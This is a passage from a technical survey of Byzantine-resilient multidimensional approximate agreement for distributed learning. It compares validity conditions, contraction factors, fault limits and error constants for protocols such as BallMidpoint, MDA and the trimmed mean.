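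Together, the honest nodes have accepted at most n vectors, so the full list of these vectors has a nonempty safe area. An individual node may lack some of the false vectors, but every group of n − f vectors on its own list is also on the full list. The node therefore intersects only hulls that are also intersected for the full list, so its safe area contains the full list's safe area. This is true of every honest node, so all their safe areas share the points in the full list's safe area.

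In an asynchronous network, nodes may also be missing some honest vectors, so Melnyk uses Gather, which gives them a common core of n − f vectors in place of the full list. A node may hold vectors outside the core, but it still leaves out only f at a time, so each of its groups includes at least n − 2f core vectors. Its safe area therefore contains the core's safe area.

To see why the factor is 1/√2, let O and r be the centre and radius of the smallest ball containing the honest vectors, and let m and ρ be the centre and radius of the smallest ball containing a node's safe area. Let q be a point that all the safe areas share.

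1. Since q is in the safe area, ‖m − q‖² ≤ ρ².
2. The points of the safe area that touch its enclosing ball surround m, so at least one of them does not lie on O's side of m. By Pythagoras, its squared distance from O is at least ‖m − O‖² + ρ². It also lies inside the honest ball, so ‖m − O‖² + ρ² ≤ r².
3. Adding the two inequalities gives ‖m − q‖² + ‖m − O‖² ≤ r². Every point m that satisfies this lies within r/√2 of the point halfway between O and q.

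All the honest nodes' new vectors therefore lie in one ball of radius r/√2.

An attack can hold the rule arbitrarily close to this factor. Melnyk puts four honest vectors at the corners of a square and five at its centre. Each of four Byzantine nodes sends a vector far out beyond a different side and arranges for only one of the corner nodes to accept it. The safe area of each corner node is then almost the triangle between one side and the centre of the square, so the node moves almost to the middle of that side. The four new vectors form a square rotated by 45 degrees, with a radius about 1/√2 times the old one, and the attackers can repeat the attack.

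The improvement comes from the ball as well as from the stronger overlap. In another of Melnyk's examples, where all the safe areas intersect, MidExtremes reduces the distance between the nodes to only 0.866 times its earlier value, while BallMidpoint reduces it to 0.577 times.

### Iterations for a thousandfold reduction

*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) emphasizes that these factors refer to different measures of spread. The table gives the number of iterations each factor implies for shrinking its own measure a thousandfold.

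| Rule | What shrinks | Contraction factor | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and Garg, n = 100, no faults | Range of each coordinate | 0.99 | 688 |
| Vaidya and Garg, n = 100, with faults | Range of each coordinate | 0.9999 | 69,075 |
| Mendes and Herlihy | Range of one coordinate at a time | 2^(−1/d) on average | 10d |
| MidExtremes | Largest distance between honest vectors | 0.935 | 104 |
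| BallMidpoint | Radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors | 0.707 | 20 |
| Lower bound for one dimension | Range | 0.5 | 10 |

The difference in measures hardly affects the comparison between the last two algorithms. Vectors at most D apart fit in a ball of radius D/√2, and vectors in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart. BallMidpoint therefore needs at most 21 iterations to shrink the largest distance a thousandfold, compared with 104 for MidExtremes. Mendes and Herlihy's rule needs more than the 10d iterations in the table to do this, because small differences in many coordinates add up. For d = 98, it takes 1,372 iterations. The rule's factor is better than that of MidExtremes only up to d = 10.

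In a synchronous network, each iteration of BallMidpoint takes two message exchanges, so 20 iterations take 40 rounds. Exact agreement with the same validity condition takes f + 1 rounds, so approximate agreement is faster only when f is at least 40. Under the fault limit, tolerating 40 faults requires at least 121 nodes in two dimensions and 3,961 in 98 dimensions. Approximate agreement therefore loses much of the speed advantage it has for single numbers, because convex validity allows so few faults that exact agreement also finishes quickly.

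The faster rule matters more in an asynchronous network, where deterministic exact protocols cannot guarantee termination. BallMidpoint's 20 iterations take at most 140 message delays, since each Gather takes up to seven. MidExtremes with the witness technique takes up to 520 delays, with 104 iterations at five delays each.

The lower bound of 1/2 only roughly indicates how much further the factor could fall. *New Contraction Bounds for Multidimensional Asymptotic Consensus in Dynamic Networks* (Aab, Melnyk and Schmid, 2026) notes that the bound was derived for one dimension. *Tight Bounds for Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus* (Függer, Nowak and Schwarz, 2017) proved it for changing networks in which any node may stop receiving messages. The bound cannot apply to whole runs in a fully connected synchronous network, where exact agreement eventually reduces the spread to zero.

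In such a network, Dolev and colleagues' bound for a single round without memory is 1/c, which equals 1/2 only if n ≤ 4f. Convex validity requires n > (d + 1)f, which makes c at least d. In three or more dimensions, the one-dimensional argument therefore does not rule out factors below 1/2.

### The cost of computing the safe area

All of these rules start from the safe area, and finding even one point in it can take too long. Vaidya and Garg describe the task as a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. For each group of n − f vectors, the program includes n − f weights that express the chosen point as a weighted average of that group. There are as many groups as there are ways to choose f vectors out of n.

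With 100 nodes, one of them Byzantine, there are 100 groups. Even for vectors with 98 coordinates, the program has 9,998 variables, which an ordinary computer can handle. With ten Byzantine nodes, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ groups and 1.6 × 10¹⁵ variables, even though the vectors can have at most 8 coordinates. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) describes both 2013 solutions as requiring exponential computation.

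A possible shortcut is to look for a Tverberg point. By Tverberg's theorem, any (d + 1)f + 1 vectors can be split into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. Removing any f vectors leaves at least one group intact, so the shared point is always in the safe area. But *Multidimensional agreement in Byzantine systems* (Mendes, Herlihy and colleagues, 2015) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding such a point in arbitrary dimension.

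The faster rules need more than an arbitrary point of the safe area. MidExtremes needs the two points that are farthest apart, and BallMidpoint needs the smallest ball that encloses the area. Függer and Nowak put the local computation for MidExtremes at order n²d, but this counts only comparing the distances between n known points. For BallMidpoint, Melnyk cites a deterministic method whose running time grows as d^O(d), but considers this step minor compared with computing the safe area.

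Dufay and colleagues reduce the computation by computing safe areas for only about log log n values at a time, with d held constant. This does not help at a billion parameters, where the fault limit requires more than a billion nodes. Each node would need to receive a billion vectors of a billion numbers each, about 4 exabytes at 32 bits per number, before it could compute the safe area.

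## Weaker limits on where the output may lie

Convex validity requires more than a billion nodes for a model with a billion parameters. Even with enough nodes, it can force a poor output. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (Cambus and Melnyk, 2023) gives an example, shown here for 100 nodes and 98 dimensions. Of the 99 honest nodes, 98 hold gradients close to the same vector v, each shifted slightly in a different direction. The last honest node holds the zero vector, and the Byzantine node copies it. The zero vector is then the only point in the safe area, so every honest node must output it, although 98 of the 99 honest gradients are close to v.

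Cambus and Melnyk divide the output's distance from the honest average by the radius of the smallest ball containing the averages of all groups of n − f vectors. No protocol can determine which of these averages is the honest one. In the worst case, the ratio is at least 2d for every protocol with convex validity, whether exact or approximate, and in the example it is 196.

A weaker validity condition can tolerate more Byzantine nodes and allow a better output. But it must permit some points outside the convex hull of the honest gradients, and a poor aggregation rule may output one far from every honest gradient.

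### Box validity

Box validity requires each coordinate of the output to lie within the range of the honest inputs for that coordinate. Running a single-number protocol on each coordinate achieves this when n > 3f. In the earlier two-parameter example, the box runs from −2 to 4 in both coordinates, so box validity allows (−0.5, −0.5), the output that reversed the training step.

Some conditions are stronger than box validity but weaker than convex validity. Xiang and Vaidya (2016), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, require the output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs when only k coordinates of each are kept, for every choice of those k coordinates. With k = 1 this is box validity, and with k = d it is convex validity. They proved that every k from 2 upwards has the same fault limit as convex validity, so even k = 2 loses the higher fault limit of box validity.

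A simple rule halves the range of each coordinate in every iteration. The nodes send their vectors by the two-exchange broadcast described earlier. If a node accepts m vectors, at most m − (n − f) of them are false. In each coordinate, the node drops that many of the lowest values and that many of the highest, then moves to the midpoint of the remaining range. At every honest node, this range contains the median of the honest values, so the midpoints of any two honest nodes differ by at most half the honest range, by the same argument as for the witness technique.

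Cambus and Melnyk bring the output closer to the honest average by adding a second box, the smallest one containing the averages of all groups of n − f accepted vectors. Each node moves to the midpoint of the overlap between the two boxes. This lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 2d to at most 2√d. They give the same contraction factor of 1/2, but they prove it only for the midpoint of the first box.

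The second box can make the range shrink less in a round. Suppose n = 7 and f = 2, with honest values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 in some coordinate. One Byzantine node gets only P to accept −100, and the other gets only Q to accept 100. P's two boxes overlap only at 0, while Q's overlap from 0.2 to 1, so P moves to 0 and Q to 0.6. The range shrinks to 0.6 instead of 0.5.

A more serious problem is that their asynchronous version can fail to converge, because nodes wait for n − f vectors without using witnesses. If four nodes hold 0, 0, 1 and 1 and messages arrive as in the earlier example, no node ever changes its value. With the witness technique, any two honest nodes have n − f whole vectors in common, which restores the factor of 1/2 for n > 3f.

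### How far away a corner can be

Let C and r be the centre and radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors. No honest vector differs from C by more than r in any coordinate, so no point in the box does either. Every point in the box is therefore within √d × r of C, as Cambus and colleagues point out. For a model with a billion parameters, √d is about 31,600.

The number of honest nodes sets a second limit, which is much lower for large models. In each coordinate, a point in the box is no farther from C than some honest vector is. Its squared distance from C is therefore at most the sum of the honest vectors' squared distances, or h × r². With 67 honest nodes, every point in the box is within 8.2r of C, whatever the dimension.

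Corners can come close to this limit. Suppose 67 honest nodes each hold a vector with a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are 1.4 apart, but the corner with a 1 in all 67 coordinates is 8.1 away from each of them.

How close an attacker can push the output to the corner depends on the rule. With n = 100, suppose all 33 Byzantine nodes send a 1 in each of the 67 coordinates. One 1 remains in each coordinate after trimming, so the midpoint rule gives 0.5. All honest nodes then agree on a vector that is 4.1 from every honest gradient and 4.0 from their average. The output of Cambus and Melnyk's rule is 2.0 from the average, and that of the trimmed mean is only 0.12 from it. All three outputs satisfy box validity. However, the trimmed mean can need hundreds of rounds to bring honest nodes together when a third of all nodes are Byzantine.

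Box validity also depends on the choice of axes. If the honest inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box is a square that contains (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the distances between the vectors unchanged but shrinks the box to the segment between the two inputs, so that point is no longer valid.

### A fixed distance from the hull

One way to avoid depending on the coordinate axes is to let the output lie within some distance δ of the honest hull. With honest inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) and δ = 0.1, the output (0.1, 0.5) is valid, although it lies outside both the hull and the box.

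Xiang and Vaidya proved that a constant tolerance δ does not reduce the number of nodes required. In the tetrahedron example, each node had to output its own corner. With a tolerance of δ, each node can output a point slightly away from its corner, but if the tetrahedron is large enough, the outputs are still far apart.

A tolerance that grows with the spread of the honest inputs does lower the number of nodes required. For f = 1 and d ≥ 3, d + 1 nodes are enough if the output may lie up to D/(d − 1) from the hull. In 98 dimensions, 99 nodes are enough instead of 100, with an output at most D/97 from the hull. Reducing the number of nodes further requires a larger tolerance relative to the spread.

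### Ball validity

In May 2026, Cambus and colleagues proposed requiring the output to lie in the smallest ball containing the honest inputs. If half the honest nodes hold (0, 0) and half hold (0, 1), the ball has radius 0.5 and centre (0, 0.5). It contains (0.5, 0.5), which lies outside both the hull and the box. Rotating the axes does not change the ball.

Keeping the output in exactly this ball is nearly as demanding as convex validity. Because Byzantine nodes can follow the protocol with made-up inputs, the output has to lie in the ball of every group of n − f vectors. These balls share a point if n > (d + 1)f, since the convex hulls inside them do. Cambus and colleagues state that no protocol can succeed with n ≤ (d + 1)f − d when f ≥ d − 1. Their counterexample uses d + 1 balls that have no point common to all of them, although any d of them share one.

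In three or more dimensions, the groups in their proof contain too few vectors. With corrected group sizes, the proof shows only that no protocol can succeed when f > d and n ≤ (d + 1)(f − d + 1). For d = 3 and f = 10, this rules out up to 32 nodes instead of 37, while 41 are enough. The result also applies to large models, because their gradients may all lie in a low-dimensional space. With 100 nodes and at least nine parameters, 18 Byzantine nodes are enough to make exact ball validity impossible.

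The fault limit improves if the output may lie anywhere in the honest ball after its radius has been multiplied by a constant c. A trusted server can then tolerate any f < n/2:

1. For every group of n − f received vectors, it finds the smallest enclosing ball.
2. For any candidate output, it divides the distance to each ball's centre by that ball's radius.
3. It outputs the point for which the largest of these ratios is smallest.

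One of the groups is the honest one, so c is at most the largest ratio. Cambus and colleagues bound this ratio using the fact that any two groups share a vector when n > 2f, so any two balls intersect. In their worst case, k + 1 equal balls just touch one another, where k is at most d. The middle of the gap between them is √(2k/(k + 1)) radii from each centre. This distance is 1.155 radii in two dimensions and stays below √2 radii in any dimension.

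The geometric median and the medoid (the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others) also satisfy enlarged-ball validity, but with larger multipliers. With n = 100 and f = 10, the guarantee holds with c = 2.25 for the geometric median and c = 3.5 for the medoid.

### From the ball to the honest average

Training depends on the distance between the output and the honest average. The average lies in the honest hull, and therefore within r of the centre C. The output lies within c × r of C. Going by way of C,

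‖output − honest average‖ ≤ ‖output − C‖ + ‖C − honest average‖ ≤ (c + 1) × r.

This bound needs no assumptions about how the data is distributed. But c is at least 1, so the bound is at least 2r even when no node is Byzantine, whereas the error of the best (f, κ)-robust rules shrinks with f/n. A single unusual honest gradient can also enlarge the ball.

Since r is at most D/√2, a multiplier of √2 allows an error of up to 1.71D, whereas a node that ignored the others and used its own gradient would be at most D from the honest average. Enlarged-ball validity therefore limits the harm an attacker can do but does not guarantee that exchanging gradients makes them more accurate.

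### The ball-inflation theorem

Without a server, honest nodes may hold different lists and choose different points. To pull them together, a rule needs a point that lies in every honest node's safe area. In September 2026, Milentijević and Schmid proved a theorem that provides one in any dimension:

If every β balls in a finite family share a point, then multiplying all the radii by √(β/(β − 1)) makes the whole family share a point.

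Any three groups of n − f vectors leave out at most 3f vectors in total. If n > 3f, at least one vector belongs to all three groups, so β = 3 and the radii need to grow by a factor of at most √(3/2), about 1.22. With β = 2, the theorem gives √2, the same limit as for the server.

The proof starts from the smallest factor λ at which the enlarged balls share a point x.

1. Consider the balls that have x on their boundary after being enlarged. The directions from x to their centres must balance, meaning that some weighted average of them is zero. Otherwise, moving x slightly would bring it closer to all these centres, and a smaller λ would do.
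2. Draw β of these balls at random, with those weights. The average of β independent unit vectors whose mean is zero has an expected squared length of 1/β. Some choice of β balls must therefore have an average direction whose squared length is at most 1/β.
3. Before being enlarged, the chosen balls shared a point y. If they all have radius R, the mean squared distance from y to their centres is at most R². It is also at least the mean squared distance of the centres from their own average, which is at least λ²R²(1 − 1/β), because each centre is λR from x and the directions nearly cancel.
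4. Hence λ²(1 − 1/β) ≤ 1, which gives the theorem. For unequal radii, the same argument works with weights that favour the smaller balls.

In each iteration of Milentijević and Schmid's synchronous algorithm, a node exchanges vectors with the others by the two-exchange broadcast. For each group of at least n − f accepted vectors, it finds the smallest ball that contains the group. It then enlarges these balls, intersects them, and takes the centre of the smallest ball containing the intersection as its new vector.

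The honest vectors form one of the groups, so the intersection lies inside the honest ball enlarged by √(3/2). The proof of BallMidpoint's factor of 1/√2 also works with this larger ball, giving a contraction factor of √(3/2) × 1/√2 = √3/2, or about 0.866. The algorithm works for n > 3f and converges faster when n is larger. With n = 100 and f = 10, any nine groups share a vector, the radii grow by 6%, and the factor is 0.75.

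In an asynchronous network, the nodes use Gather. Three groups must now share a vector from its common core of n − f vectors, which requires n − f > 3f, or n > 4f. A node may also lack some honest vectors, so the proof must compare the node's safe area first with the ball around the honest vectors it received and then with the ball around all honest vectors. This weakens the contraction factor to √15/4, or 0.968. Shrinking the radius a thousandfold takes up to 215 iterations, or 1,505 message delays. The box rule with witnesses takes 10 iterations, or 50 message delays, to shrink the range of every coordinate a thousandfold.

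Milentijević and Schmid also analyse a version that does not enlarge the balls. In a synchronous network it requires n > (d + 1)f, as BallMidpoint does in two or more dimensions, and it has the same contraction factor. BallMidpoint is the better choice there because it keeps outputs in the convex hull.

### Why a shrinking ball can drift

With convex or box validity, each round's honest region lies inside the previous one, so the outputs stay inside the starting region. Balls don't guarantee this, because a ball can be smaller than the previous one and still extend outside it.

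A contraction factor alone does not prevent the nodes from agreeing on a point far outside the honest ball. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, and a round moves the honest nodes to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both on its edge. The new ball has radius 0.8 and centre (0.6, 0), so it reaches as far as (1.4, 0). If the same thing happened in every round, the radius would shrink by a fifth each time, but the centre would move 0.6 + 0.48 + 0.384 + … = 3 in total. The nodes would then agree on a point three times the original radius from the original centre.

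Milentijević and Schmid control the drift by proving that, in every iteration,

distance the centre moves + γ × new radius ≤ γ × old radius.

This means the new honest ball, enlarged by γ, lies inside the old one enlarged by γ, so all later values stay inside the first honest ball enlarged by γ. The inequality holds because the centre can move far only if the radius shrinks a lot. The new values lie in a ball centred halfway between the old centre and the point the safe areas share, and this ball is smaller the farther apart those two points are.

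The smallest γ for which the proof works is √6 (about 2.45) in the synchronous case with n > 3f, and 2√10 (about 6.32) in the asynchronous case. By the (c + 1) × r bound, the output can be up to 3.45r from the honest average in the synchronous case and 7.32r in the asynchronous case. More honest nodes reduce the multiplier here too. For n = 100 and f = 10, the synchronous multiplier is 1.60.

### Local computation and the exact alternative

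The ball rules examine every group of n − f vectors. With ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, there are 120 groups of seven. The algorithm without a server must also examine larger groups, which brings the total to 176. With 100 nodes and f = 33, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ groups of 67. The box rule only has to sort n numbers per coordinate.

The number of parameters affects the computation much less than the number of groups does. Smallest enclosing balls depend only on the distances between the vectors, so ten nodes with a billion parameters each can compute the 45 distances once and then work in nine dimensions. Once the server has found all the balls, choosing its output is a convex problem, for which efficient methods exist. The last step is harder in the algorithm without a server. It must find the points of the intersection that are farthest from a given centre, and the search can get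 stuck at a point that is only locally the farthest. Milentijević and Schmid let nodes stop this search early with a rougher centre, which slows contraction and increases the multiplier. They leave efficient implementations to future work.

In a synchronous network, exact consensus avoids most of these difficulties. The nodes agree on a shared list of vectors in f + 1 rounds, and each applies the server's rule to it once. For n > 3f, the ball-inflation theorem limits the multiplier to √(3/2), or 1.22, because the ball cannot drift in later rounds. With n = 100 and f = 33, exact consensus takes 34 rounds. The approximate algorithm has a multiplier of 2.45 and takes 98 rounds (49 iterations of two exchanges each) to shrink the radius a thousandfold. With f = 10, exact consensus takes 11 rounds and the approximate algorithm takes 50. For the same reduction, the approximate algorithm is faster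 only when f is at least 98 if at least a quarter of the nodes are Byzantine, or at least 50 if a tenth are.

Under box validity, approximate agreement keeps the advantage it has for single numbers. With n = 100 and f = 33, the 1986 algorithm shrinks the range of every coordinate a thousandfold in 10 rounds. Shrinking the Euclidean distance between nodes by the same factor takes at most 14 rounds, however many parameters the model has, because any two points in the box are at most √(2h) × D apart.

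The table includes Milentijević and Schmid's guarantees for minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the group of received vectors that are closest together. Their multipliers add up the largest possible movement in every round, so the true values may be lower.

| Validity condition | Network | Fault limit | Contraction factor | What shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (BallMidpoint) | Synchronous | n > max(3, d + 1) × f | 0.707 | Radius of the honest ball |
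| Convex (BallMidpoint) | Asynchronous | n > max(3, d + 2) × f | 0.707 | Radius of the honest ball |
| Box (midpoint of the trimmed range) | Synchronous, or asynchronous with witnesses | n > 3f | 0.5 | Range of each coordinate |
| Ball with radius × 2.45 | Synchronous | n > 3f | 0.866 | Radius of the honest ball |
| Ball with radius × 6.32 | Asynchronous | n > 4f | 0.968 | Radius of the honest ball |
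| Ball with radius × 7 (MDA) | Synchronous | n > 4f | 0.667 | Largest distance between honest vectors |
| Ball with radius × 11 (MDA) | Asynchronous | n > 7f | 0.8 | Largest distance between honest vectors |

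## Averaging agreement and its equivalence to collaborative learning

The error in a gradient step is the distance between the aggregate and the honest average, and validity conditions limit it only indirectly. For example, Cambus and colleagues' 2026 bound for ball validity allows an error of (c + 1) × r. El-Mhamdi and colleagues limit the error directly in a problem they call averaging agreement. They proved that this problem is equivalent to training a model without a trusted server. A protocol for either problem yields one for the other, with essentially the same error constant.

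### Two definitions

In averaging agreement, each honest node starts with a vector, and a whole number N sets the precision. D is the largest distance between two honest inputs. A deterministic protocol achieves C-averaging agreement if, for all inputs, every N and every attack,

- any two honest outputs are at most D/2^N apart;
- the average of the honest outputs is at most C × D from the average of the honest inputs.

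To reach a tolerance ε, the nodes need N ≥ log₂(D/ε). The constant C may depend on n and f but not on N, so the drift of the honest average stays bounded as the required precision increases. For randomised protocols, the limits apply to mean squares and become D²/4^N and C²D².

If the honest inputs are again 1, 2 and 3 and all three nodes output 2.5, the average has moved by 0.5, which is a quarter of D. The definition does not require outputs to lie in a hull, a box or a ball. Convex validity is a stronger requirement. No point in the honest hull is more than D from the honest average, so every protocol that satisfies convex validity achieves C = 1.

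For collaborative learning, let F_j be the loss of honest node j, F the average of the honest losses, and θ̄ the average of the honest nodes' final parameters. K is, as before, the largest distance between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same θ. An algorithm achieves C-collaborative learning if, for every δ > 0,

- the mean squared distance between the two honest models that are furthest apart is at most δ²;
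- the mean squared length of the gradient of F at θ̄ is at most ((1 + δ) × C × K)².

So the nodes end up with nearly the same model, at a point where the slope of the honest nodes' average loss is at most about C × K. A slope of zero would mean a minimum or some other flat point, which for a neural network is not guaranteed to be a good solution.

### The learning algorithm

El-Mhamdi and colleagues build the learning algorithm out of any protocol for C-averaging agreement. All honest nodes start from the same random parameters, using a shared seed. In step k, each honest node

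1. estimates the gradient of its own loss at its own parameters, from a batch that grows over time;
2. runs averaging agreement on the gradients with N = ⌈log₂ k⌉, which divides their spread by at least k;
3. subtracts γ times the result from its parameters;
4. runs averaging agreement on the parameters with N = 1, which halves their spread.

After the last step, the nodes use the shared seed to pick a step at random and return their parameters from that step. The proof bounds the average over all steps and gives no separate bound for the last one, though El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect that returning the last model would be more efficient in practice.

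Why agree twice? Suppose the honest gradients have a spread of G in every step. After the gradient agreement, the updates in step k still differ by up to γG/k, and without step 4 these differences can add up. Over 1,024 steps they come to 6γG, over a million to about 11γG, and they keep growing by half of γG whenever the number of steps doubles. With step 4, the gap between models follows

new gap ≤ (old gap + γG/k) / 2,

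and so it shrinks roughly like γG/k.

Dropping the gradient agreement instead would leave a permanent gap of about γG, because each node would step along its own gradient and the parameter agreement would only halve the resulting spread. It would also reduce accuracy, because each agreement may move the average by C times the spread it starts from. That spread is 2γG here, so the shift has the same effect as a gradient error of 2CG. In the full algorithm, the gradient agreement contributes an error of CG and the parameter agreement's contribution fades as the models converge, which is why the definition contains C × K.

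The split into two agreements may not be necessary. By the same arithmetic, a single agreement on the updated parameters with N = ⌈log₂ k⌉ would shrink the gap like γG/k and leave an error that tends to CG. El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a single agreement per step, with N = 1, when all honest nodes draw from the same data distribution. The honest gradients then differ only through sampling noise and the small gap between models. Larger batches shrink the noise, and both the gap and the final gradient fall below any chosen δ, whatever C is.

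### Assumptions and number of steps

The theorem assumes that

- no honest loss is ever negative;
- each honest loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β × ‖θ − θ′‖ between any two points θ and θ′;
- the noise in a gradient from a single data point has a mean square of at most σ², and different nodes' noise is independent;
- the nodes know an upper bound on their losses at the starting point;
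- K is finite and greater than zero.

Smoothness and bounded noise are standard assumptions. A finite K is a stronger assumption than it looks, because K is the largest difference between the nodes' gradients over all possible θ. If two nodes have the losses θ²/2 and θ², their gradients are θ and 2θ. The difference grows without limit, so K is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though both losses are lowest at 0. Ordinary linear regression has this problem whenever the nodes' features differ in scale or correlation, unless θ is confined to a bounded region.

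The number of steps grows like 1/δ³, so halving δ takes eight times as many steps. Early steps have extra error because the gradients are noisy and the models are still some distance apart. This extra error shrinks like 1/√k, so it takes on the order of 1/δ² steps to become negligible next to C × K. The proof bounds the error at each of those early steps by the same large value, and then needs about 1/δ times as many later steps to make their effect on the average small.

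This looks pessimistic, because errors of 1/√k at step k average about 2/√T over T steps. Summing them step by step therefore seems to need only about 1/δ² steps, provided the batch size grows fast enough. The algorithm's learning rate of δ/(12β) doesn't change this, since the effect of starting far from a minimum also fades within about 1/δ² steps.

### From learning back to agreement

The other half of the equivalence is much shorter. Suppose the nodes have an algorithm for C-collaborative learning and want to agree on vectors x_j. Each honest node gives the algorithm the loss

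F_j(θ) = ½‖θ − x_j‖².

The gradient of this loss is θ − x_j. Two honest gradients at the same θ differ by x_j − x_k, so K equals D. The gradient of the average loss at θ̄ is θ̄ minus the average of the honest inputs. The learning guarantee therefore limits the distance between θ̄ and that average to (1 + δ) × C × D, which is the averaging condition with a slightly larger constant. To meet the agreement condition, the nodes choose δ no larger than D/2^N, which requires knowing D or a lower bound on it.

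This direction matters mainly for impossibility results, because any limit on how well nodes can average vectors also limits how well they can learn, however they use their data.

### Minimum-diameter averaging

MDA, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' more accurate protocol, is for asynchronous networks with n > 6f. In every round, a node sends its vector to all others and waits for q vectors, where q is at most h. It finds the group of q − f of these vectors with the smallest diameter (the largest distance between two members) and replaces its own vector with their average. Some group of q − f is entirely honest and has a diameter of at most D, so the chosen group's diameter is also at most D, and no vector in it can be far from the honest ones.

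Take n = 100, f = 10 and q = 90. Each node averages 80 vectors, and at most 10 of them are false. Two nodes' groups can differ in 10 false vectors, which are at most 2D apart because both groups contain some common honest vector, and in 20 honest vectors, which are at most D apart. Their averages therefore differ by at most

(10 × 2D + 20 × D) / 80 = D/2.

One round can also move a node's vector up to 0.347D from the honest average. As the spread halves every round, the total movement is at most 0.347D × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 0.69D. With q = h, the general formula simplifies to

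C = f(3h − 2f) / (h(h − 5f)).

The denominator reaches zero at n = 6f, where the protocol fails, as an example shows. With n = 6 and f = 1, suppose the honest nodes hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The Byzantine node sends −1.99 to the nodes at −1, and one of the 1s is slow to reach them, so they receive −1.99, −1, −1, 0 and 1. Dropping the 1 leaves a diameter of 1.99, while dropping the −1.99 leaves 2, so they drop the 1 and move only to −0.9975. The Byzantine node does the same to the nodes at 1, with the signs reversed. By sending values still closer to −2 and 2, it can make the contraction arbitrarily slow.

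El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that MDA takes time exponential in q when f is a fixed fraction of q. In the example there are 5.7 trillion groups of 80, but a node need not list them. It can guess a diameter and look for a pair of vectors further apart than that. One of the two must be removed, so the node tries both options and repeats until it has removed 10 vectors or no such pair is left. This creates at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches per guess, and about 12 guesses are enough to find the right diameter among the 4,005 pairwise distances. With 1,000 nodes and f = 166, this shortcut no longer helps. A node that trusts its own vector can avoid the search by discarding the f received vectors furthest from it, which takes time proportional to d × q but requires n > 7f.

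### Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast

The second protocol works for n > 3f, the best possible bound. If n ≤ 3f, the attacker can split the honest nodes into two groups of at most f and delay all messages between them. Each node then receives vectors from too few honest nodes to outvote f Byzantine nodes that all report the same vector z, so it has to output z, whatever z is.

The nodes use reliable broadcast and witnesses, as described for single numbers, so that any two honest nodes share at least n − f vectors. Each node then takes the trimmed mean of every coordinate. In the example, one iteration multiplies every coordinate's range by at most f/(n − 2f) = 1/8. This is faster convergence per iteration than MDA, but each iteration takes up to five message delays instead of one.

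In each coordinate, the honest average moves by at most 2f/h times the honest range, regardless of the number of iterations. The bound is looser when the coordinates are combined, because the diagonal of the honest box can be much longer than D. El-Mhamdi and colleagues bound the diagonal by 2√h × D, which gives C = 4f/√h. For n = 100 and f = 10, C is 4.2.

That bound can be halved. In each coordinate, the square of the honest range is at most twice the sum of the honest vectors' squared distances from their average. Since no two honest vectors are more than D apart, summing over all coordinates shows that the diagonal is at most √(h − 1) × D, which lowers the constant to 2.1. The diagonal is also at most √d × D, so the trimmed mean has a better constant than MDA for vectors with up to nine coordinates, but few models are that small.

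### What a constant above 1 means

As with the bound for ball validity, a protocol with C above 1 has a weaker guarantee than the nodes would get by adopting one honest node's vector, which is always less than D from the honest average.

A collaborative learning algorithm with C = 4.2, or 2.1, also has a weaker guarantee on the average loss than a node that trains alone. If an honest node ignores the others and trains until its own gradient is zero, every other honest gradient at that point has a length of at most K, so the gradient of the average loss there is shorter than K. The collaborative algorithm's remaining guarantee is that the honest nodes end up with nearly the same model.

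MDA does better, with C = 0.69, but its constant rises quickly with f. For n = 100, it is 0.89 at f = 11, 1.17 at f = 12, and 10.5 at f = 16, the largest f that MDA tolerates. These are upper bounds on the damage, and a real attack may do far less.

### Error that no protocol can remove

In an asynchronous network, no protocol that waits for q vectors per round can achieve a C below (h + 2f − q)/h. With q = h this is 2f/h, or 0.22 in the example. Suppose 70 honest nodes hold 0 and 20 hold 1, the ten Byzantine nodes behave like honest nodes holding 0, and messages from ten of the nodes holding 1 are slow. A node holding 0 then receives 80 zeros and 10 ones. It can't rule out that the ones come from Byzantine nodes and the missing values are 0. In that case D would be zero and it would have to output 0, so it outputs 0 here too, and agreement requires the other honest nodes to do the same.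 The honest average is 20/90, so the output is off by 0.22. When Byzantine nodes are few, MDA's constant approaches 3f/h, one and a half times the 2f/h bound.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues state a bound of f/h for synchronous networks but don't prove it. An argument that Liu and colleagues use for optimization proves it. Suppose 80 nodes hold 0, ten hold 1 and ten hold −1, and all of them follow the protocol.

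- If the nodes holding −1 are Byzantine, the honest average is 10/90, or 0.11.
- If the nodes holding 1 are Byzantine, the honest average is −0.11.

The messages are the same in both cases, so the nodes holding 0 must give the same output in both. That output is at least 0.11 from one of the two averages. Since D is 1 in both cases, C is at least f/h.

This argument holds for any number of rounds and however closely the outputs agree, including under exact consensus. It also holds with signatures and with a trusted server. Cambus and Melnyk make the same remark about their own lower bounds. With the quadratic losses above, the argument also applies to training, where nodes cannot guarantee a final gradient shorter than (f/h) × K in the worst case. The error arises because honest data differ and a false vector can imitate an honest one, so making all outputs identical does not remove it.

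Exact consensus can still improve the constant somewhat. If the nodes agree on a shared list and each applies MDA to it once, the output is at most (2f/h) × D from the honest average. Without a shared list, repeated MDA can move the average a little in every round, which raises the bound to (2f/(h − 3f)) × D in a synchronous network. In the example, the bound is 0.22D with the shared list and 0.33D without it, and the lower limit for both is 0.11D. Agreeing on the list takes 11 rounds, while repeated MDA shrinks the spread a thousandfold in 7.

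For single numbers, exact consensus cannot improve on the constant that approximate agreement achieves. When every node has a value or a default for all n nodes, the trimmed mean differs from the average of the honest values by at most f/h times their range in every round, and f/h is the best possible constant.

| Protocol | Network | C | n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
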